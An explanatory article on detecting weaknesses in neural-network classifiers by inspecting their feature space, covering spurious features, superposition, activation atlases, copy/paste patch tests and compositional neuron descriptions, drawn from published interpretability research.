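# Finding Weaknesses in a Classifier by Inspecting Its Feature Space

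## What a feature space is and how it can expose a weakness

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "hummingbird" or "bee", or a film review "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Each number is the activation, for a given input, of one neuron, the unit that outputs it. Using one layer's activations as coordinates makes every input a point in a space called the layer's feature space. Researchers also call this point an embedding of the input.

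Developers mostly judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. Accuracy doesn't show how the network arrived at those answers. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) cites the example of a network trained to distinguish camels from cows. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so the network associated green pasture with cows and failed on cows on a sandy beach. Testing it only on photographs of cows on grass would not have exposed this weakness, but inspecting its features and how much each one adds to each class might have.

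### From features to a decision

The layer that matters most here is the penultimate one, the last before the class scores. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, treat a deep network as a linear classifier on top of learned features. The earlier layers turn the input x into a vector of activations z = (z_1, …, z_m) through many nonlinear steps. After that, only one weighted sum per class remains:

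logit_k = Σ_j w_kj z_j + b_k

The logit is the raw score of class k, w_kj is the weight from feature j to class k, and b_k is a constant for the class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The product w_kj z_j is the contribution of feature j to class k. Since contributions add up, anyone who has the weights can split a score into its parts exactly. This doesn't work for neurons in earlier layers, because their effect on the score passes through further nonlinear steps and depends on the activations of other neurons.

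The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature. An input feature is a property of the input, such as a red feeder in the photograph. A neuron is one coordinate of the feature space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, v_1 z_1 + … + v_m z_m, which a researcher treats as a single feature. An input feature may not have its own neuron, or even its own direction, and this causes much of the method's difficulty.

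### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, "hummingbird" and "bee", and three features, which respond only to a long beak, a red feeder and a striped body, respectively. In this invented example, the weights are (2.0, 1.5, −0.5) for "hummingbird" and (−0.5, 0.2, 2.0) for "bee", and the constants are zero. For a bee on a feeder, the activations are (0, 3, 1.5).

| Feature | Activation | Contribution to "hummingbird" | Contribution to "bee" |
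|---|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red feeder | 3 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Striped body | 1.5 | −0.75 | 3.0 |
| Logit | | 3.75 | 3.6 |

The classifier outputs "hummingbird", although it has detected stripes and no beak. If the feeder feature is set to zero and everything else is unchanged, the scores become −0.75 for "hummingbird" and 3.0 for "bee", so the classifier correctly outputs "bee".

Ordinary test photographs would barely reveal the problem. A hummingbird at a feeder, with activations (2, 3, 0), scores 8.5 for hummingbird and −0.4 for bee. A hummingbird in flight, (2, 0, 0), scores 4.0 and −1.0, and the classifier also gets a bee on a flower right. If ten photographs in a test set of 2,000 show a bee on a feeder, and the classifier gets only those wrong, its accuracy is 99.5 percent. Someone inspecting the weights can see the flaw without any such photograph, because the feeder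 feature adds to the hummingbird score with a weight of 1.5, which is large for an object that isn't part of a hummingbird. An empty feeder, (0, 3, 0), would score 4.5 for hummingbird and 0.6 for bee. Researchers have found a real image classifier that used bird feeders as evidence of hummingbirds.

Unlike the named features in the example, the neurons in a real network are only numbered, so somebody has to find out what they respond to. This can reveal three kinds of weakness: a spurious feature, one feature used for unrelated things, and information that the network has lost.

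### Spurious features, and why training favours them

Singla and Feizi call a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition. They call it "spurious" if it tends to occur with the object but isn't part of it, as fingers do with sticking plasters. Such a correlation in the data becomes a weakness only when the model uses it to predict the class.

Training makes this likely because it adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples, and any cue that reduces them will serve. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Robert Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" for the result in 2020. That same year, Shah and colleagues built a dataset to show how strongly networks prefer simple cues. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the label. *From the Loss Landscape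 to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks of every size they trained relied on the digit alone, and that replacing the photograph had no effect. But when the same paper treats the top ranks in a spectral analysis as a network's most important features, it does find networks that use the photograph.

A shortcut can keep a network from learning the real signal. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made of d values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values agree, so neither predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The paper proves that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples with a wide margin, so they produce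 almost no further correction and it nearly stops learning the true signal. Accuracy tends to 100 percent on examples that follow the shortcut and to zero on those that break it, even with about as much data as would be enough for the network to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

The proof holds only if the exceptions become rarer as d grows. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a fixed share of exceptions, the network can eventually learn the true rule in a separate group of neurons, while the shortcut neurons remain. A network that does well on both groups of examples may therefore still contain the shortcut, which matters to anyone inspecting its features.

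A network can learn a shortcut even when other features predict the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks that learn from a few coarse patterns in an image, although the many fine patterns are more predictive. The coarse patterns leave the fine ones with too little gradient, the signal that drives learning.

How much data would it take to dislodge a shortcut? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer by treating training as compression. A model p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits for every example whose label it predicts imperfectly, so N examples cost L(p) + N·D(p) in total. A shortcut is cheap to describe and costs more per example. Setting the two totals equal gives the size of dataset at which the core feature becomes the cheaper choice:

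N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

In the invented example, bees rarely appear on feeders, so the shortcut adds only a very small penalty per photograph, which makes the denominator small and N* very large. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with a misleading colour. Across their configurations, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which trained networks changed from one feature to another. More data did not always help, though. In a variant with complicated but highly predictive watermarks, networks trained on larger datasets eventually shifted from the digit towards the watermark. The theory assumes that the competing models use entirely separate features, but real networks blend them.

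### One feature for unrelated things

Suppose the stripe neuron in the example also responded to bicycle wheels. The final layer has only one weight from that neuron to "bee", so a wheel that activates it to 1.5 adds the same 3.0 to the score as the stripes did. Unless other neurons with negative weights cancel this increase, a bicycle can push the classifier towards "bee".

Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present independently with probability p, share a single number h = f_1 − f_2. A positive h means the input has the first feature, and a negative h means it has the second. This encoding fails only when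 both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². If each feature occurs in one input out of a hundred, the encoding fails on one input in ten thousand. Using the number for one feature and dropping the other would give an expected error of 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for sharing. Rare features can therefore share space with little error on average, but the errors occur on the unusual inputs that combine them.

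Superposition is only one possible reason a neuron responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that two features may lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, so they look mixed to a researcher who inspects single neurons, but no information is mixed up and rotating the coordinates separates the features. Accident can also play a part. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work in which random starting weights, regularisation and noise aligned several features with one neuron early in training, and further training reinforced the overlap.

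So a polysemantic neuron is a reason to look for a weakness, but it does not establish what the network is doing. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Single neurons can also sometimes be the right unit to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe language models as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Researchers train these small networks to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features.

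### Lost information

A network can also fail because its earlier layers have discarded the information needed to tell two inputs apart. Suppose the network is g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the chosen layer and g is the rest. If two inputs x and x′ have equal features, f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for any g, so enlarging or retraining the later layers cannot separate them. Nearly equal features have a similar effect. If z and z′ are the two inputs' features at the penultimate layer and w_k is the weight vector for class k, their logits for that class differ by w_k · (z − z′), which is at most the length of w_k times the distance between z and z′.

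A classifier has to discard some information, such as lighting and pose. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore compare the network with an oracle, such as a human judge. The network has a weakness when two inputs produce the same activations but the oracle would label them differently.

Jacobsen and colleagues used an image network that they could run backwards to show how much of an image a classifier can ignore. The network's last layer contained 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that did not affect its decision. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the same class scores as the first. The network's error rate was close to that of common image classifiers, and the researchers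 produced the same failure in an ordinary classifier by searching with gradient descent. They trace the problem partly to the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for representing everything relevant to the class once a few features are enough to predict it.

Other researchers have found such collisions from different starting points. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one photograph until its features nearly matched those of another, though it still looked almost the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues began with noise and altered it until its activations matched those of a natural image (*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, 2023). They did this for ten image networks and asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. When the images had been matched at late layers, people did little better than guessing,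 while the networks still recognised the images. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026), almost empty pictures were the closest match to a chosen image, among 1,000 competitors, in 85.8 to 94.1 percent of trials.

All of these inputs are artificial, so they don't show how often natural inputs collide. A more everyday example comes from *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026), which considers models that score how well a caption fits an image by comparing their embeddings. If the text encoder represents only which words occur, it maps "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" to the same point, and any image scores the same with both. Deployed encoders do map such captions to different points, but Lo cites benchmarks on which strong models perform close to chance when choosing between them.

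A table of feature contributions can't show what information the feature space has lost, because a distinction that no feature captures has no weight. To find such losses, researchers have to look for different inputs that map to the same point in the feature space.

### Reading a feature

Much of the work on image classifiers uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes with roughly 1,300 training images each. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer, so its final layer has about two million weights, too many to inspect one by one. For each class, Singla and Feizi average each feature's contribution over the images that the network assigns to that class, then inspect only the five features with the highest averages.

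The simplest way to find out what a feature responds to is to look at its most activating examples, the images for which its activation is highest. A person compares them and names what they have in common, but they often share several things. If nearly every feeder in the collection has a hummingbird beside it, the top images for a feature that responds to feeders will show hummingbirds too. A heatmap narrows the choice by marking the regions of an image that drive the activation. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap showed that a feature responded to the ground rather than to the water or sky. In another, it covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, so it was still unclear which of them the feature responded to.

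They settled the cougar case with a method close to feature visualisation, which makes an image instead of choosing one. An optimiser starts from a photograph or from noise, x_0, and searches for the change δ that maximises the activation z_j(x_0 + δ). When they applied the procedure to the cougar photograph, it amplified the wires. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that the results on ordinary networks often look meaningless to people. Extra constraints on the optimiser improve the results somewhat but may hide something the network uses. Experiments have also shown that visualisations can mislead the people who rely on them.

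### Adversarial training

One way to get more readable features is to train the network differently. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless alter the output. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the worst permitted change to each one:

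minimise over θ: average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(x + δ, y; θ)

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ε for the largest change allowed. In practice, an inner loop searches for the most damaging δ, and an outer loop adjusts the weights to withstand it. Researchers call the result a robust model.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that the features become easier to read because a robust network must ignore tiny changes in pixel values, as people do. It cannot depend on faint patterns that such changes would erase, so it has to use larger structures of the kind that people also see. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) had made a similar argument and found that changes which fool a robust model often give the image visible traits of the wrong class. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, plain feature visualisation on robust models produced recognisable patterns,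 and different starting images led to the same patterns. Matching the features of a target photograph now produced an image that resembled it.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a common type of permitted change to the input, adversarial training acts like a penalty on the summed size of the gradients with respect to that input. Such penalties push many values towards zero, so the heatmaps highlight fewer pixels.

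Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that robust models also have fewer features to fit into each neuron. He trained toy networks to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi set the feature strengths by hand, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but not whether it operates in image classifiers.

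This method has drawbacks. Robust models tend to be somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Their features are easier to interpret when the data are images, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that this may not hold for other kinds of data. Even with images, the improvement is partial. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that adversarial training did more than any other change Feather and colleagues tried to make matched images recognisable to people, but did not make them fully recognisable. A company is also likely to deploy a different model from the robust one, so a spurious feature found in the robust model is worth looking for in the deployed model but may not be there.

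### Testing a reading

A name such as "feeder neuron" is a hypothesis. The images behind it show that the neuron's activation correlates with feeders, but the neuron may be responding to red plastic or blurred garden backgrounds. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. They place the claim that some decoder can read the feature from the activations near the bottom, and the claim that the network uses the feature near the top. Showing that the network uses the feature requires an intervention, which means changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output.

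A researcher studying a classifier can intervene on a neuron's activation or on the photograph. Setting the activation to zero, as in the invented example, tests how the neuron affects the decision. If the bee then gets its correct label, the neuron helped cause the error, whatever it responds to. Changing the photograph tests whether the neuron's name describes what it responds to. The researcher can remove the feeder, paint it blue, or paste a feeder into a picture of a bee on a flower, and watch both the activation and the predicted class. If a blue feeder doesn't activate the neuron but a red bucket does, the contribution of 4.5 was real but the name was wrong. A developer who relied on that name to repair the classifier would collect photographs of bees on feeders, when the training set lacked bees near anything red.

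## Mapping a network's activations to find features shared by unrelated classes

Reading neurons one at a time is slow, and it can miss features that the network represents as combinations of neurons. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI (2019) instead mapped the combinations that occur when a network processes real images. They compare neurons to letters, which tell you much less about what English can express than its common words do. Their "activation atlas" shows one layer's feature space as many small synthetic images. Using it, they found a baseball detector that also supported the class "great white shark", then fooled the network by pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale.

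### Making the atlas

The network was InceptionV1, known for winning the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. It is a convolutional network, which means that it applies the same neurons to every overlapping patch of the previous layer. One photograph therefore produces hundreds of activation vectors at a layer, one for each position. To make an atlas of a layer, Carter and colleagues took these steps:

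1. They ran a million random training images through the network and kept the activation vector from one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. They placed the million vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep points close together if they were neighbours in the original space.
3. They drew a grid over the plane.
4. In each cell of the grid, they averaged the original activation vectors, which can have 512 numbers each.
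5. They made an image for each average and put it in its cell.

The last step is a form of feature visualisation. To make an image for an average vector v, an optimiser would normally maximise the dot product h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. But a dot product can be large because a few neurons are very active, even if h otherwise has little in common with v. Carter and colleagues therefore also multiplied it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

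(h · v)^(n+1) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)^n = (h · v) × cos(h, v)^n

The extra factor favours images whose activations point in the same direction as v. Rescaling the feature space so that it was no longer stretched in some directions also improved the images, though the researchers did not fully understand why.

In the atlas of a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill one corner. Fur appears below them, followed by legs on various kinds of ground, then bare sand, which blends into water. Parts of this layout suggest where the network might go wrong. The watery cells supported "starfish" and "sea lion" although they showed no animals. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the cells that showed people supported objects that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". The people in these images had a uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspected came from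 the training photographs.

### Finding which class an activation supports

To label each cell with a class, Carter and colleagues estimated how much every activation vector adds to every logit. They multiplied the activation by the gradient of the logit, the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes:

attribution of h to class k = h · ∇_h logit_k = Σ_j h_j × ∂logit_k/∂h_j

This is exact at the network's last layer before the logits, because the gradient there is the fixed set of weights. Each term of the sum is therefore the contribution defined earlier, for one position in the image. The attributions from all positions add up to the logit minus the class's constant.

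At earlier layers, the attribution only approximates the effect of removing an activation, because later steps are nonlinear and the gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. Suppose the logit equals max(0, h − 2) for a single activation h. At h = 3, the gradient is 1, so the attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. But setting h to zero lowers the logit by only 1, from 1 to 0.

The gradient at an earlier layer also depends on the rest of the photograph, so the same activation can support a class in one image but not in another. The researchers averaged the attributions within each cell to get the cell's typical effect. In the earliest layers, these averages were tiny and the top classes were fairly arbitrary, because it is hard to identify a class from a simple texture without its surroundings.

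### Comparing two classes

One class's weaknesses are hard to find in an atlas of everything a layer represents, so Carter and colleagues also made class atlases. These keep only the activations that support a chosen class and arrange them in a new layout. The researchers preferred to make these layouts with t-SNE, another algorithm for placing points on a plane.

The features such an atlas can reveal depend on how the activations are filtered. One filter keeps an activation only if it supports the chosen class more than any other. That would remove many of the fish that appear beside snorkellers, since a fish may add to the "snorkel" score but add more to the score of another class. The other filter keeps every activation with a large enough attribution to the chosen class, even if it supports another class more. This second filter is better for finding borrowed features, which may belong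 mainly to another class.

To compare two similar classes, the researchers plotted the activations for both in one picture. An activation's horizontal position showed the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE placed similar activations near each other vertically. Activations far to one side represented cues that the network used to prefer that class over the other, so a person could look there for cues that made no sense.

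In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the snorkel side had clear tubes, as expected, and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side had shark-like creatures and a round, shiny, metallic feature that strongly supported "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks.

The baseball example comes from the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark". Carter (2019), in Google's announcement of the same title, describes a class atlas for the shark that contained the expected water and triangular fins, but also something that looked like a baseball. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. At the last layer, where attributions are exact, this detector supported several ball classes, most strongly "baseball".

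Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Some invented logits show how one detector can have both effects. In this example, which ignores whatever the ball covers up, each unit of the baseball detector's activation adds 1 to the shark's score and 3 to the baseball's.

| Logit | No baseball | Small baseball (2 units) | Large baseball (5 units) |
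|---|---|---|---|
| Grey whale | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Great white shark | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| Baseball | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The ball always adds more to "baseball" than to "shark", but "shark" starts much closer to the top because the photograph already shows a large grey animal in water. This may be why *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes such attacks as much easier between related classes.

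The third comparison was between "frying pan" and "wok". Cells on the wok side resembled noodles and strongly supported "carbonara", a pasta dish that is another ImageNet class. Noodles pasted into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the score for the original class less than the earlier patches had. Carter and colleagues explained this by the position of the noodle cells, which lay nearer the middle of the plot because their attributions to the two classes differed less.

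### Reused features and spurious features

The baseball and the noodles both led to wrong answers, but for different reasons. OpenAI's post on the atlases attributes some of the successful attacks to overloaded feature detectors. It treats the noodles separately, as "correlated, but not causal", and compares them to the errors behind unfair or biased decisions. In the terms used earlier, noodles are a spurious feature. They do appear in woks, and the researchers suspected that the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. Even a perfectly accurate noodle detector can therefore lead the classifier to a wrong answer.

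Baseballs, by contrast, don't normally appear with sharks. Google's announcement calls the baseball a shortcut too, but no correlation between the two objects is needed to explain it, because the network responds to a visual pattern they share. A developer could try to fix the wok problem by adding photographs of frying pans with noodles. Fixing the shark problem would require photographs that train the network to distinguish stitching from teeth, and it is less obvious which ones would do that.

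Sharing a feature between classes isn't a flaw in itself. In another example from Carter and colleagues, a group of window detectors in a middle layer supported "fireboat" and, even more strongly, "streetcar". The network could still tell the two apart by the water around fireboats and the buildings around streetcars. In the altered whale photograph, the other features didn't outweigh the support for the wrong class.

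It's also possible that the "baseball and shark" detector responds to only one thing, such as red marks on a pale surface, and that people see two concepts because they have two names for what activates it. We can't tell from the atlas. The pasted photographs also don't prove that the error passed through this detector, since a baseball activates many others. Setting the detector's activation to zero would directly test whether it did.

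### Testing the patches

A single altered photograph could be a lucky choice, so Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each comparison, including the one they had already used, on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the class they wanted the network to get wrong. This is the first copy/paste test in this line of work. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, this rose to about 1 in 2, which is what an attacker with several attempts could achieve.

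Any patch hides part of the photograph, which might be enough to change the classifier's answer. As a control, the researchers compared each patch with one of random noise. This helps separate the effect of the baseball from the effect of covering part of the whale. But many other solid objects might also have worked, so patches showing unrelated objects would have been a stricter control.

OpenAI gives higher figures for individual patches. Noodles in the corner fooled the network 45 percent of the time, and some attacks on overloaded detectors succeeded up to 93 percent of the time. The overall rate of 2 in 5 is lower because it averages over strong and weak patches. If one patch in a set of ten works on 93 percent of images and the average is 40 percent, the other nine average about 34 percent. The 93 percent figure is therefore evidence that this network had at least one severe weakness,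 but it is a poor guide to how well a typical idea from an atlas will work.

Carter and colleagues did not present their method as an efficient way to attack a classifier. Adversarial patches, which an optimiser designs to fool the network, work much more reliably. Not every class comparison revealed a usable patch, some of the suspicious-looking cells had no effect, and the researchers tested only one network. They expected a different approach to work better for a systematic search, and *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) later replicated all known successful attacks of this kind without human involvement. But the atlas led the researchers to look for these patches, and without it people would be unlikely to think of testing a whale classifier with baseballs.

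### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can show only activations that occur in its sample. Carter and colleagues generally used a million activations, though 100,000 were often enough. They took them from the training images because they wanted to know what the network had learned. The atlas is therefore a poor guide to inputs unlike the training data, and it will have few examples of the rare combinations in which shared features are most likely to interfere.

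The atlas also loses what the researchers call compositional structure. A network can combine a few hundred neurons in an enormous number of ways, and a map of the combinations that occurred gives little idea of what a new combination would do. There is also no way to line up the atlases of two layers, or of two slightly different models, so a developer who retrains a network to remove the baseball problem can't simply compare the atlases from before and after.

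Averaging the activations in each grid cell can also produce misleading images. If a cell contains the activation vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), their average is (2, 2), which may not resemble anything the network computes for a real image. The synthetic image for that cell could then appear to show a feature shared by two classes, even though the averaging created it. Large cells make this more likely and can hide important features. Grouping the vectors with a clustering algorithm such as k-means would keep each average closer to real activations, but Carter and colleagues tried several such algorithms and found the resulting images harder to interpret.

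How far can one trust the positions on the map? UMAP and t-SNE can produce different layouts from the same activations, and each depends on its settings. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, identified a more basic problem. For each point x_i, t-SNE first converts distances into weights that describe how likely every other point is to be its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

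Here, σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood. The algorithm then looks for positions on the plane that give similar weights. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels, so the weights and the map stay the same. With a large enough C, all the points are almost equally far apart, yet the map can still show well-separated clusters.

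The added constant doesn't change which points are nearest to each other. An atlas uses the map mainly to decide which activations to average, so the constant matters less for an atlas than for someone interpreting the distances between clusters. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), analysts commonly interpret such distances, even on maps that don't preserve them.

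Other results do limit how far the neighbourhoods can be trusted. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE often places distant outliers inside ordinary clusters. In an atlas, averaging the activations in each cell would hide such an outlier. They also showed that adding a single point can destroy a clear division into two clusters. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can keep all neighbours close and all other points apart. For typical patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions must grow with the logarithm of the number of points.

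Making the map several times and keeping only what recurs is a sensible precaution, but it isn't sufficient. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows that the clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise.

The three findings on InceptionV1 are less vulnerable to these problems than the atlas as a whole. The horizontal axis in the two-class plots comes from attributions rather than the projection, and the researchers then used photographs to test what they had noticed.

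### Atlases since 2025

In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) applied atlases to medical images. Their classifier for stained tissue was a linear layer trained on top of UNI, a large pathology model that they left unchanged. UNI is a transformer, which combines information across the image differently from InceptionV1. They made the atlases with t-SNE and the same attribution formula, mostly from layer 14 of 24, because earlier layers represented simple patterns and later ones were more fragmented.

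Carter and colleagues interpreted their synthetic images themselves, whereas Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists to label theirs independently. They measured the pathologists' agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For nine types of colorectal tissue, κ was 0.58. An earlier version of the study, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), reports 0.82 for a few broad cancer groups but only 0.11 for eleven specific cancers. In the tissue atlas, the labels that the researchers assigned by attribution matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists' labels matched each other.

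The earlier version attributes the overlap between similar cancers to real pathological complexity, not to artefacts of the visualisation. The published paper says only that the overlap and the experts' disagreement vary together, and it warns against treating positions on the map as measurements of the original space. Gustav and colleagues suggest that experts could use atlases to check whether a model relies on staining differences or other quirks of a dataset. Their study does not demonstrate this by finding such a flaw and confirming it with altered images, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

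Other recent maps differ in what each point represents. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) make one point per neuron. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most and average the patches' embeddings in CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. This lets users search for neurons by typing a word such as "watermark". It also lets them compare different networks, which they could not do with Carter and colleagues' atlases.

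Dreyer and colleagues found both kinds of weakness in this way. One ResNet-50 used the same mop-like feature to recognise mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A second, more extensively trained ResNet-50 had a separate feature for the dog, but it used palm trees, carts and Indian people as evidence for "ox". Dreyer and colleagues tested this on generated pictures with these cues but no ox. When the pictures had only one cue, their "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from those of real ox photographs, but when they had all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Testing by pasting in one object at a time could miss this kind of weakness.

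*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maps 32,000 features that a sparse autoencoder learned from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Splitting activations into features this way recovers some of the structure that atlases lose. For many ImageNet classes, the paper also reports a feature that is active everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is present. Someone looking for spurious backgrounds who saw this feature respond to the grass around a rabbit could easily mistake it for a grass detector, although grass alone would not activate it.

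## Describing single neurons, from scene classifiers to CLIP

With an atlas, a person has to look over a map and notice something odd. Another approach is to describe what each neuron responds to, then use the description to work out which inputs should fool the network. Mu and Andreas (2020) did this in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, using logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" as descriptions.

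### Fitting a formula to a neuron

Their main network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as "swimming hole" and "corridor". They studied the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, using photographs in which people had already marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, they took these steps:

1. They enlarged the neuron's activation map to the size of the photograph.
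2. They kept only the pixels with the top 0.5 percent of the neuron's activations across the whole dataset. These pixels form the neuron's mask.
3. They scored each concept by how well its pixels overlapped with the mask.
4. They kept the ten best concepts, extended each with further concepts using AND, OR and NOT, kept the ten best formulas, and repeated this up to a length of ten concepts.

The score is intersection over union:

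IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either)

Suppose a neuron's mask has 100 pixels, "water" covers 300, and the two overlap on 60. The IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. If 200 of the water pixels are blue and only 5 of those are in the mask, "water AND NOT blue" covers 100 pixels and overlaps the mask on 55. Its IoU is 55/145, or 0.38, so the longer formula describes the neuron better.

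Longer formulas corrected some misleading names. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", but a longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest responded to at least some unrelated things.

The fit was still poor in absolute terms, with an average IoU of 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, up from 0.059 for single concepts. This is partly because the masks are small. If a concept covers 2 percent of all pixels, a mask covering 0.5 percent can't score above 0.25. The search may also miss the best formula, because Mu and Andreas kept only ten candidates at a time to avoid an exhaustive search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in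 this setting would take 280 trillion operations. Finally, a formula can contain only labelled concepts. A neuron that responded to vertical rails was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the dataset had no label for rails.

### From a formula to a wrong answer

These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so Mu and Andreas could find the neurons with the largest weights for a class and look for formulas that made no sense for it. The neuron for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole". Colouring the water in a photograph blue changed the prediction to "grotto", both in this network and in several others trained on the same data. Another neuron supported "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room" in the original network but not in all the others. The first error probably comes from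 the training photographs, and the second from how this network shares neurons between concepts.

They repeated the exercise with a language model that classifies pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it had a positive weight for "contradiction". The model correctly predicted that a sentence about three women preparing a meal implies "The ladies are cooking". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the correct answer became "neither", but the model predicted "contradiction".

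The scene classifier tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated well-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31), while the language model tended to be less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). Judging what a sentence implies takes more than checking which words occur, so a neuron that closely fits a formula about word occurrence is probably a shortcut. But Mu and Andreas presented their altered inputs as individual examples, so we don't know how often such edits succeed.

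### Written descriptions

To escape the fixed list of concepts, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, trained a model called MILAN to write descriptions of neurons. They first showed people the image regions that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each neuron. MILAN learned from these answers, and for a new neuron it takes the 15 images with the highest activations, E, and searches for the description d with the highest value of

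log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

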